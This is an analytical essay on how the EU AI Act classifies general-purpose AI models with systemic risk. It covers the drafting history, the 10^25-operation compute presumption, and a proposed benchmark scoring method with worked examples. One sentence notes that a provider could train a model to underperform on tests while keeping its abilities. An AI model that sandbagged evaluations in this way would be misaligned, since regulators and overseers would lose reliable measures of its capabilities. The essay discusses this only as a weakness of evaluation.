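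The November draft used compute as evidence for the capability condition. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes a prominent July 2023 paper that had suggested 10^26 operations as an example of a "simple approach" to identifying dangerous models. On the estimates in the earlier table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 each took less than that to train, so under the draft the Commission would have had to rely on evaluation, reach or designation to place them in the upper tier.

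The presidency does not seem to have expected evaluation to play much of a role at first. In its covering note, it told the ambassadors that the proposal "initially classifies" models using "two quantitative thresholds", compute and business users, and did not describe the capability test. It added that the Commission could "keep benchmarks up to date", but the draft article on updating mentions only thresholds. Either the drafters forgot to include benchmarks in that article, or the presidency was using the word loosely to mean the thresholds.

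Benchmarks also appear in an annex to the draft, which lists three things the Commission should consider when designating a model: the number of parameters or the quality or size of the training data, the cost of training, and "performance benchmarks".

The draft changed the grounds on which a provider could object. In October a provider would have objected by showing that its model wasn't very capable. From 28 November it had to show that the model, "exceptionally", posed no systemic risk although it met the requirements. This wording suits a provider whose model is highly capable but harmless much better than it suits the company with the failed training run, which objects that its model was never capable. That company has to rely on the word "presumed" in the compute rule.

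### The last week before the deal

On 1 December, the day the ambassadors were due to discuss the presidency's approach, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a proposal that would no longer have used capability to separate the tiers. Its upper tier, also called "high-impact", would cover models that had shown significant impact in society. The AI Office would set the threshold, which could be based on measures such as the number of paying customers, the applications built on the model, the total number of users of those applications and the number of queries. Other measures would serve as a fallback if nobody could measure impact well enough by the time the law applied.

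CRFM's proposal used benchmarks only in a report that every provider would publish. CRFM favored impact as the criterion, arguing that governments should direct scrutiny to where a technology affects people and should legislate cautiously given the great uncertainty about the models. Under this approach, the extra duties would begin only after a dangerous new model had spread, because a model has no users on the day of its release. A capability test can in principle identify such a model before it spreads.

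The fourth version of the text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dates from 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. It has no separate condition for reach. Instead, it moved the figure of 10,000 business users to the annex on designation and made reach part of the definition of systemic risk. It left the sentence on capabilities and benchmarks unchanged but lowered the compute figure from 10^26 to 10^25. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the negotiators had discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26.

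This version also has the Commission update the rules through delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block. In November the presidency had said it intended to insist on implementing acts, because they gave governments more influence, but would have to make some concessions to Parliament. The change in this article is consistent with such a concession, but the two drafts do not show whether it was one. The same paragraph also adds a power "to supplement benchmarks and indicators", which was not in the November draft.

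A less conspicuous change may have mattered more for the capability test. The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The 6 December version limited this duty to models with systemic risk, though other providers still had to document the results of their evaluations. Under the November draft, the AI Office could have expected comparable results for all general-purpose models, including strong models trained with little compute. The later version required such results mainly from companies whose models had already been classified as having systemic risk.

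### What changed in the final Act

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, and technical work on the text continued into 2024. The table below compares the main versions. "Same" means no substantive change from the column to the left.

| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Upper tier** | "Very capable foundation models" | General-purpose models "with systemic risk" | Same | Same |
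| **Capability standard** | Beyond "the current state-of-the-art" | "Match or exceed" the most advanced models | Same | Same |
| **Evaluation in the classification rule** | None yet; tools to follow | "Appropriate technical tools", including benchmarks | Same | Same |
| **Compute presumption** | No figure | 10^26 | 10^25 | Same |
| **Market reach** | Separate tier for widely used systems | Separate condition, presumed at 10,000 business users | Part of the systemic-risk definition; criterion for designation | One of two alternatives in the definition; criterion for designation |
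| **Provider's objection** | Model isn't very capable | Model poses no systemic risk | Same | Same |
| **Updating** | Implementing acts | Implementing acts, for thresholds | Delegated acts, for thresholds, benchmarks and indicators | Same |
| **Benchmarks in the annex** | No annex | One of three criteria | One of seven criteria | Same |
| **Duty to evaluate the model** | All providers | All providers | Upper tier only | Same |

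The last round of editing changed little in the test itself, but it made one small substantive change to the definition of systemic risk. The December version required a significant market impact due to the model's reach "and" actual or foreseeable harm. The Act says "or", so a model with few users can now pose a systemic risk if the harm it could cause is serious enough. This brought the definition closer to a test of capability, because a model's abilities matter before anyone has adopted it.

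Annex XIII of the Act is a tidied version of the December list, which had grown to cover training compute, the types of input and output, the number of registered end users, and "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model". The list also included the old reach condition. The Act keeps the threshold of 10,000 business users in the annex, but reaching it no longer classifies a model automatically. It now creates a presumption of high market impact, which the Commission considers when it designates a model.

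The editors also fixed the cross-references that broke when the reach condition was deleted. In the December version, the Commission would designate models equivalent to "points a) and b)", although point b) was by then the designation rule itself. Providers had two weeks to notify the Commission when their models met "points (a) or (b)", so they would have had to report the AI Office's own designation decisions. The Act refers only to point (a) in both places.

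The corrected notification rule helps a little in deciding whether a provider below the compute threshold must notify. The editors chose to refer to the capability condition in paragraph 1 rather than the compute figure in paragraph 2, which counts against the Commission's narrower view, though perhaps they were only fixing the numbering. Another change, made in the December version, favours the Commission. It added that the two weeks can start when it "becomes known that these requirements will be met". A company can know in advance that a training run will exceed a number of operations, but it can hardly know that the result will match the best models, so the drafters were probably thinking of compute.

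The puzzling mention in Article 51(3) of thresholds in paragraph 1 is left over from an earlier draft. The November draft referred to "the thresholds listed in the paragraphs above", and it had two, one for compute and one for business users, each in its own paragraph. The December version dropped the business-user threshold but kept the phrase. Someone then seems to have replaced "the paragraphs above" with the numbers of the remaining paragraphs.

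The negotiators probably did not intend the plural to let the Commission set a numerical capability threshold under paragraph 1, such as a minimum benchmark score, because in earlier drafts the plural had a plain meaning that later edits removed. A lawyer could still argue that the plural is deliberate and allows such a threshold. The power to supplement benchmarks and indicators is a better basis for a minimum score, because the negotiators added that power on purpose.

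## Why did training compute become the working presumption?

The legal condition in Article 51 is capability, but the only figure in it that a company can compare with its own model is a number of operations. Most published arguments for this arrangement appeared after the political deal of December 2023. They help in judging the choice but are poor evidence of why the negotiators made it.

### Reasons on record from the time

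The Council presidency turned to compute in October 2023 because nobody had tools for measuring capabilities, and recital 111 justifies compute as an approximation of capabilities. Recital 112 gives timing as a further reason. Training takes "considerable planning", including allocating computing resources in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold (*Recital 112*, put online by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX).

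Bas, an outside adviser, argued in a paper he wrote for the negotiators that October that compute correlates strongly with performance and is easy to measure and monitor. He also noted that Parliament's draft already required providers to document the computing power they used, so the information would exist anyway. He listed drawbacks too. The price of compute was halving roughly every 30 months, performance on many individual tasks was hard to relate to compute, and on some tasks models got worse as they grew. Some narrow systems, such as models for drug discovery, carried serious risks despite using little compute. The main weaknesses of the measure were therefore in print before the negotiators adopted it, although no evidence shows how many of them read his paper.

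The European Commission gave its own explanations after the Act became law. In its questions and answers, it presents the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models and estimates that training a model of that size costs tens of millions of euros. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the same purpose for any later change to the figure. These statements give the figure's purpose but don't explain why a count of operations serves it better than a test.

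The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) studied the question only after the December deal. It began with an internal study involving two outside experts, which led to a preliminary report in 2024 on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk. According to the editors of the follow-up work, one clear conclusion was that more scientific work was necessary. The JRC then engaged 15 outside experts, and in October 2025 it announced their six studies, which had also informed the Commission's guidelines. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote the study on compute, which appears in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. It has the same main title as *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler that contains the fullest argument for using compute in regulation. Heim worked on both, so their agreement is weaker evidence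 than agreement between two independent teams would be.

### The two-week clock

The two weeks for notifying the Commission can start as soon as a provider knows that its model will meet the requirements. To find when a provider could know this from compute, Erben and colleagues divided the development of a large model into stages. The table follows their timeline, and its last column adds what a provider could learn from tests at each stage.

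| Stage | Timing | Knowledge of compute | Knowledge of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the hardware | 3–12 months before training | Rough maximum | Guesses from earlier models |
| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | Rough estimate from planned size and data | Guesses from earlier models |
| Small trial runs | 2–6 weeks before | Better estimate, based on the trials | Forecasts from small models |
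| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | Reliable estimate | Forecasts from small models |
| Training | Usually 2–6 months | Running total | Tests of unfinished versions |
| End of training | – | Final total | Tests of the trained model |

The study recommends notification when the company allocates chips to the training run, because by then it has a reliable estimate of the training compute but hasn't yet done most of the computation. Elsewhere, the study places this point up to four weeks before training. These timings are approximate because companies keep their development processes secret.

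Suppose a company commits its chips on 15 February, starts training on 1 March and finishes at the end of June. If committing the compute triggers the duty to notify, the company must tell the Commission about the model by 1 March. If a test result triggers it and the final tests come back on 15 July, the deadline is 29 July, almost five months later. The company could then release the model on 16 July, before notifying the Commission, and still meet the deadline.

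Testing unfinished versions would recover some of the lost time, but Heim and Koessler point out that results depend on when in development testers examine a model. Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. An unfinished model that looks ordinary may therefore match the leading models two months later. Companies can try to forecast how the finished model will perform, but Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagree so much.

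A deadline that starts with a test result also gives companies a reason not to test. A company necessarily knows how many chips it has reserved, because it has to pay for them, but it can easily put off running a benchmark. The final Act requires only providers already in the upper tier to evaluate their models.

The five months of early warning are less useful than they seem. At the start of training, the Commission learns which chips the company will use, for how long and at what expected efficiency, but nothing reliable about what the model will be able to do. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this information may be of limited use for assessing risk. They recommend two further submissions, one when training is complete and another when the model is final.

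Early notification also makes the classification harder to contest, because the provider has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the model's design or functions with those of existing models. That comparison would be useless to a provider whose training run later goes badly, because the plan looked fine. The provider's best evidence would be poor test results, which it wouldn't have until months after the notification.

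### What a count of operations avoids

Any company spending millions on chips already tracks the numbers needed for a compute estimate. The formula and the hardware method also give similar results. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

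Evaluating a model costs more than measuring its training compute and gives a less clear-cut result. Someone has to choose the tests, run them and interpret the scores, and Heim and Koessler note that researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. For mathematics alone they name three competing benchmarks. Compute is already a single number, but an overall evaluation score requires deciding how much each ability counts. That decision can change the ranking, as it did with the three invented models in mathematics and coding.

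The result of an evaluation also depends on the tester. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the model's answer, and a model may fail a task it could do with better prompts or tools. A company that wants a low score can train its model to do badly on the test without losing the ability. Lowering training compute is less attractive, because with the same algorithms and data it usually produces a weaker model.

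Counting operations still requires judgement, though of a different kind, because someone must decide which operations to include. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Leaving out the self-play would shrink the total by a factor of more than 500. Erben and colleagues would include it, because the games depended on the model's state at the time. They would exclude generating synthetic data that could just as well train another model, even though recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Compute still has an advantage over evaluation, because the Commission can settle such questions once, in advance, for all providers.

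In principle, outsiders can also check a compute figure without access to the model. Cloud companies record how many chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. An evaluation is harder to verify, since the verifier may have to repeat it and make sure the tested model is the one on sale.

The Commission would struggle to get independent records. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act lets the Commission demand data from cloud companies. A provider could also split a training run among several cloud companies. Without these companies' records, the Commission can compare the provider's two estimates with each other and with its reported energy use. This would reveal a mistake or a careless lie if the mismatch were large, but it would not detect false figures that were consistent with each other.

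Heim and Koessler say another advantage of a compute threshold is that it exempts companies that can't afford large training runs. They estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. The Commission's estimate is much higher, in the tens of millions, partly because theirs covers only chip rental for the main run, at an optimistic price. The threshold protects small companies less as chips improve, because the number of operations a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

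Even some who want a capability test accept compute for the time being. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a comment on the Commission's guidelines in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute "for now" because relying fully on benchmarks would leave companies without legal certainty. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, the best models soon reach the top scores, and there is no standard way to run them. The comment nevertheless asks the Commission to add a capability-based alternative.

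### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as only a rough indicator of risk. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risks. Each of these links is loose, so the link between compute and risk is looser still. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

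One argument for compute is that a crude measure is acceptable if the duties that follow from it are cheap and easy to reverse. Costly or permanent duties need a more accurate measure, which usually takes more work to obtain. Compute should therefore serve as a first filter, since it removes the great majority of models, which are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm, with very little work. The remaining models undergo evaluations and risk assessments, which determine the safeguards each one needs.

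Other laws work in a similar way. Heim and Koessler mention ecological risk assessments, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and only then examines the site closely. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. Reaching that number is a reason to examine a platform, though it doesn't prove that the platform is harmful.

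This argument explains why the Act's most demanding tests come after classification, although a company might expect those tests to determine the classification. If classification is only a filter, this order makes sense, because thoroughly evaluating every model to find out which ones need a thorough evaluation would defeat the filter's purpose.

The Act only partly fits this design. Heim and Koessler approved of its duties to notify, evaluate and report incidents, but acknowledged that its duties to reduce risks and protect the model against theft may be too demanding for models selected by a crude filter. They hoped that codes of practice would vary these duties according to each model's test results. They also expected that if a model placed in the upper tier because of its compute turned out to be harmless, its provider could get it removed by contesting the classification. The Commission's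 later guidelines make this harder than Heim and Koessler assumed, because the Commission will not consider safeguards and the duties stay in force while it examines the provider's arguments.

A compute filter would also miss a model that falls below the threshold but matches the best in the world. That model would never reach the second stage, so someone would have to identify it another way. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could eventually combine compute with capability evaluations to catch the most capable models. But they would not use evaluations as the first filter, because companies can't run them cheaply and early enough.

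American rules also use training compute, generally with a higher threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also set the threshold at 10^26. In the two state laws, compute is part of the definition of a frontier model, whereas in the EU it is evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities. A European provider can therefore try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model performs badly, but a California developer with a failed training run of 2 × 10^26 operations can't escape the definition that way.

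### Does compute still track capability?

The presumption makes sense only while models with more training compute tend to be more capable. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations*, a legal news summary, said that greater efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for good answers) undermined the threshold. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, warns more broadly that compute thresholds may tie the law to particular technologies and business models without reliably capturing the level of risk.

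Erben and colleagues accept much of this. Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. In one experiment, a model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Such small models still lack the larger ones' flexibility across subjects, so the result is better evidence of performance on one benchmark than of general capability.

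The division of compute between stages of training has also changed. For Llama 3.1, fine-tuning on examples took roughly 1% as much compute as the main run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of R1's training compute after the main run, mostly to improve the model's reasoning. The Act counts these later operations, but they seem to add more ability per operation than the main run does, so two models with the same total can differ widely in ability. Distillation makes total compute an even less reliable measure of ability, because a smaller model can gain abilities from another model whose training compute doesn't count under the Commission's guidance.

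Computation used at inference, when a model is run, doesn't count toward the threshold. Models such as OpenAI's o1 work through a problem at length before they answer, and they do better the more computation they use. Erben and colleagues leave inference out because they expect the companies that use a model to decide how much computation to give it. That argument is weak for o1, since OpenAI itself built the long reasoning into the model, and users get the improved ability whatever the training total was.

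The evidence on the correlation is mixed. Across 231 language models, larger training runs were clearly associated with lower prediction error. But Erben and colleagues describe the correlation with average performance over many tasks as weak, and say that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on individual tasks. Article 51 depends more on the average, because general-purpose models are meant to handle many tasks. Even so, a weak correlation is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which, as the European Commission reproduces it, calls for thresholds as well as benchmarks to be "strong predictors".

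Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold is meant to identify frontier models, so it doesn't have to track a fixed level of ability. The leading companies have so far put their efficiency gains into larger training runs rather than cutting costs. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A more efficient method may let a rival match last year's leading models while staying below the threshold, but by then the leading companies have more capable ones. If an efficient model does catch up with those, the Commission can designate it.

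DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits this reply because it matched GPT-5 with far less compute, but only after the leading models had surpassed GPT-5. However, this is a single case, and without a compute estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, nobody can show that a larger training run gave that model its lead.

The reply also defends the use of compute better than it defends the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues say that this threshold already covers models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend 10^26, the figure in the November 2023 draft, with a review twice a year, and want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One of their options is a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That would make the compute rule relative, like the definition of high-impact capabilities, but would make it harder for companies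 to plan.

Raising the threshold would remove old models from the class but would not catch capable models trained with little compute. Lowering it to catch those would bring in hundreds of ordinary models. Erben and colleagues also write that compute thresholds would become useless as an early warning if companies stopped training new base models and kept improving old ones with later training that takes little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025, but they report that DeepSeek was the only company building reasoning models that had published details of how it trained them, so outsiders might not notice such a shift in the compute figures.

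Erben and colleagues propose using test results to check compute reports, by investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared total. Such a result could mean that the provider had understated its compute or had found a better way to train, and the Commission would need to look at the training records to find out which.

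## How could benchmarks identify high-impact capabilities?

The Commission could spot a suspicious compute report with only a rough idea of how well a model should perform, but to classify a model by its capabilities, it would need a rule that turns test results into a yes or a no. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked out such a rule in their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre. It combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number and compares that number with a reference model's.

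The study is outside advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position. Its method is designed to find models that fit the definition in Article 3(64), and the study leaves open whether the method would be suitable for classification under Article 51(1)(a).

### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that researchers generally accept, and suggest more than 100 citations or regular use in companies' own comparisons as signs of acceptance. They think a benchmark should measure general ability or add a skill that the others don't cover. It should also be public, so that providers can test their own models, and require no more than roughly $1,000 and three days' work by one skilled person.

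A benchmark also mustn't be saturated, which they define as having its three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. This rule is lenient. HumanEval passes because its three best scores in their data are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, although they suspect that it no longer separates the leading models. They would let the regulator assume a lower maximum, for example when some of a benchmark's official answers are wrong.

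A drawback of requiring public benchmarks is that their questions can end up in a model's training data. The study suggests adding hidden questions that only the authority holds, but a provider couldn't use those to assess its own model.

The study proposes six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | In the worked example? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many subjects, with ten possible answers each | Yes |
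| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Yes |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | Yes |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software (50 of the 500 tasks) | No |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering (a smaller "lite" selection) | No |

SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench test models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a code editor. The worked example leaves out both benchmarks, so its formula measures how well a model answers questions and writes short programs, but not how well it carries out a long task.

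If providers run the tests themselves, the regulator should prescribe the conditions. For the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the model would reason in writing before answering, without first seeing solved examples. Providers would run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs of each of the others. For the agent benchmarks, they would give the model a standard set of tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues only need to compare models, so they don't ask for the best performance that each model can reach. This works if better tools would help all models about equally, but if one model would gain much more than the others, the comparison would underestimate its relative capability.

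### From several scores to one number

A lead of ten percentage points means more on a benchmark where most models score between 60% and 80% than on one where they range from 10% to 90%. The study therefore standardises the scores. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average score of all the models from each model's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. A standardised score of 1 then means one standard deviation above average on any benchmark.

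The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combination of standardised scores on which the models differ most. With two benchmarks, each model would be a point on a graph. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the other, so the points would form a long cloud sloping upwards. The line along the length of the cloud is the first principal component, and a model's score is its position along that line. A second component, at right angles to the first, would show which models are better at one benchmark than their overall level suggests. With four benchmarks, the graph has four dimensions, but the method is the same.

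Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the scores. The first component accounted for 69% of the variance, a measure of how much the models' scores differ, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. They interpret the first component as "general capabilities", although PCA only finds the direction in which the models differ most. Their interpretation is reasonable here because all four benchmarks contribute almost equally (23% to 26% each), so a model can't score high on this component through mathematics alone.

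They took the idea from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Scaling laws describe how performance improves with training compute, and researchers usually find them by training a series of models of different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan and colleagues instead collected results for 77 existing models from 21 families, where a family is a group of models that a developer builds in much the same way but in different sizes. On eight benchmarks, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the top three together for about 97%.

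Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

S is the capability score and C is the training compute. The numbers θ and ν differ between model families. Within a family, multiplying the compute by ten adds a fixed amount to the score, but the starting level and the size of the gain vary between families. Two models from different families can therefore reach the same score with very different amounts of training compute, so a benchmark test and a compute threshold can give different results.

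Ruan and colleagues also showed that their components could predict results on other tests. Using weaker models' results, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks. This partly supports leaving agent benchmarks out of the worked example. However, they generally used three components for such predictions, while Hobbhahn and colleagues keep only one.

### Working the formula

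Standardising the scores and applying the weights takes several steps, but for a fixed set of models they reduce to a single line:

Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

M is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. Each result goes in as a fraction, so 76.3% becomes 0.763. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it vary least, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 24 for HumanEval. Its share of the component is still no larger than the others'. Subtracting 5.25 makes the average score of the 33 models zero.

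For DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, the calculation is:

2.60 × 0.763 + 3.27 × 0.551 + 2.30 × 0.662 + 1.98 × 0.884 − 5.25 ≈ 1.81

The study's figure is 1.83 because it was calculated with more decimal places than were printed. The threshold for high-impact capabilities is the reference model's score. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Published score |
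|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B pass, while Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B fail. Llama nearly matches GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, and most of its shortfall is on GPQA-diamond.

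Rounding the weights can change the result for models near the threshold. With the printed formula, GPT-4o scores 0.98 and narrowly fails the test, even though it is the test's reference model. A regulator would have to publish the exact weights or calculate the reference score with the same rounded formula.

Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach this threshold. The choice of reference model has a much larger effect than the rounding. Hobbhahn and colleagues say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025. Their data include neither, but do include o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, which scores 2.79. With o1-preview as the reference, only o1-preview and o3-mini would pass.

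### Three steps, a simpler average and regular updates

Running every benchmark on every model would be wasteful, so the study proposes to test in three steps. The percentages are illustrative.

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% is presumed not to have high-impact capabilities, and testing ends.
2. The provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%.
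3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the full score.

The first step removes 19 of the 33 models. None of those 19 would have reached GPT-4o's full score, so the shortcut does not change the outcome for this set.

The second step is ambiguous. It excludes a model that scores lower than "40% and 45% respectively", which could mean lower on either benchmark or only on both. Llama 3.1 405B scores 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5, so it is excluded under the first reading but goes on to the third step under the second. It eventually fails under both readings, but its provider would need to know whether to pay for the agent benchmarks, which are the most expensive.

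Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, which they recommend if the authority wants a method that many people can understand. It puts all benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average, using either the PCA weights or weights that the authority chooses. With equal weights, GPT-4o averages 63.8%, Qwen2.5-72B 64.7%, Mistral Large 63.5% and Llama 3.1 405B 59.3%. The same nine models reach the line as under the full formula, so little would be lost by using the average, and a provider could check its result with simple arithmetic. Letting the authority choose the weights would make clear that how much mathematics counts is a policy choice.

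Every six months, the authority would review the benchmarks, the threshold, the list of classified models and the testing instructions, perhaps with the help of an expert group. It would set the new threshold between the weakest model it considers among the most advanced and the strongest model it doesn't. The authority would therefore have to decide roughly which models are among the most advanced before calculating the threshold. It would then use the threshold to apply that judgement consistently to other models.

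### Models on which compute and benchmarks disagree

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The usual convention for such models is to count only the active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, puts the main training run at 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute formula then gives:

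6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The survey also reports that the training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. If these chips ran at the speed the Commission assumes for the H100 in its example, the training used about 5 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Both estimates are well below the threshold of 10^25.

Epoch AI provides estimates for the other models. Its figure for Mistral Large is for Mistral Large 2, and the tested version is an update of that model.

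| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Benchmark score | Reaches GPT-4o's score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| Mistral Large | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |

A model can pass either test and fail the other. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, but scores 1.3 points lower. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also reports higher scores for DeepSeek-V3 on multilingual, programming and mathematics benchmarks. A developer's tests of its own model are weak evidence by themselves, but these agree with tests that Hobbhahn and colleagues ran separately.

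Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's small models o1-mini and o3-mini probably took less than 10^25 operations to train. In the study's ranking of 33 models, o3-mini comes first and o1-mini third. If Epoch AI is right, the presumption does not cover either model.

Such a comparison needs compute estimates that don't depend on benchmark scores. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 by working backwards from its benchmark scores, so using that figure to show that compute and benchmarks agree would be circular. The Mistral figure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it draws only partly on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested the benchmark-based method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, almost twice the real figure, which would have wrongly put the model above the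 threshold.

The first component doesn't closely follow model size among the 33 models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B with less than a fifth of the parameters. This counts against *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford (Kearns, 2026), which argues that the first component mostly reflects model size. If that were right, a regulator would be running expensive tests to measure something that providers already know.

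Kearns also argues that capabilities extracted with PCA fit the benchmarks used to find them but predict performance on new tasks poorly. On a large public collection of benchmark results, his own method, which separates the effect of model size from the capabilities, predicted unseen benchmarks more accurately. This objection is harder to answer because Recital 111 calls for strong predictors of systemic risk, and the four benchmarks don't include the tasks that matter most for that risk, such as attacking a computer network.

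How much the two tests disagree also depends on the reference model. If o1-preview were the reference, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B would fail both tests. Llama 3.1 405B would still be above the compute threshold but below the capability line.

### Is the score stable enough to draw a line?

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their method by altering the data and checking whether the ranking of the 33 models changed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks whether each pair of models is in the same order in both rankings. Tau is 1 if every pair keeps its order and −1 if every pair reverses.

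The study first added random noise to every benchmark result. With a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, tau was 0.97, meaning that only about nine of the 528 pairs among the 33 models changed order. At 5 points, tau was 0.91. For 10 points, the study gives two values, 0.72 and 0.82, without explaining why.

Leaving out one benchmark at a time gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and leaving out two gave values between 0.80 and 0.88. When they recalculated the weights after removing models at random, tau averaged 0.98 even with 20 of the 33 models gone. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, but call these tests preliminary.

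A stable ranking is not enough for a legal test, because classification depends on a few models close to the threshold. Most of the 528 pairs are of models far enough apart to keep their order under almost any disturbance.

Mistral Large misses the line by 0.05. The effect of noise on a model's score follows from the multipliers in the formula. If each of the four results has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.025, the error in the total has a standard deviation of:

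0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

That is two and a half times Mistral Large's distance from the line. If each model's measured score is its true score and the line stays fixed, Mistral Large would pass about one in three repeat tests. Qwen2.5-72B, which is 0.12 above the line, would fail about one in five. GPT-4o would fail half the time, because it is exactly on the line. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are too far from the line for noise of this size to change their results. Noise could therefore explain two of the four disagreements between compute and benchmarks, but not the other two.

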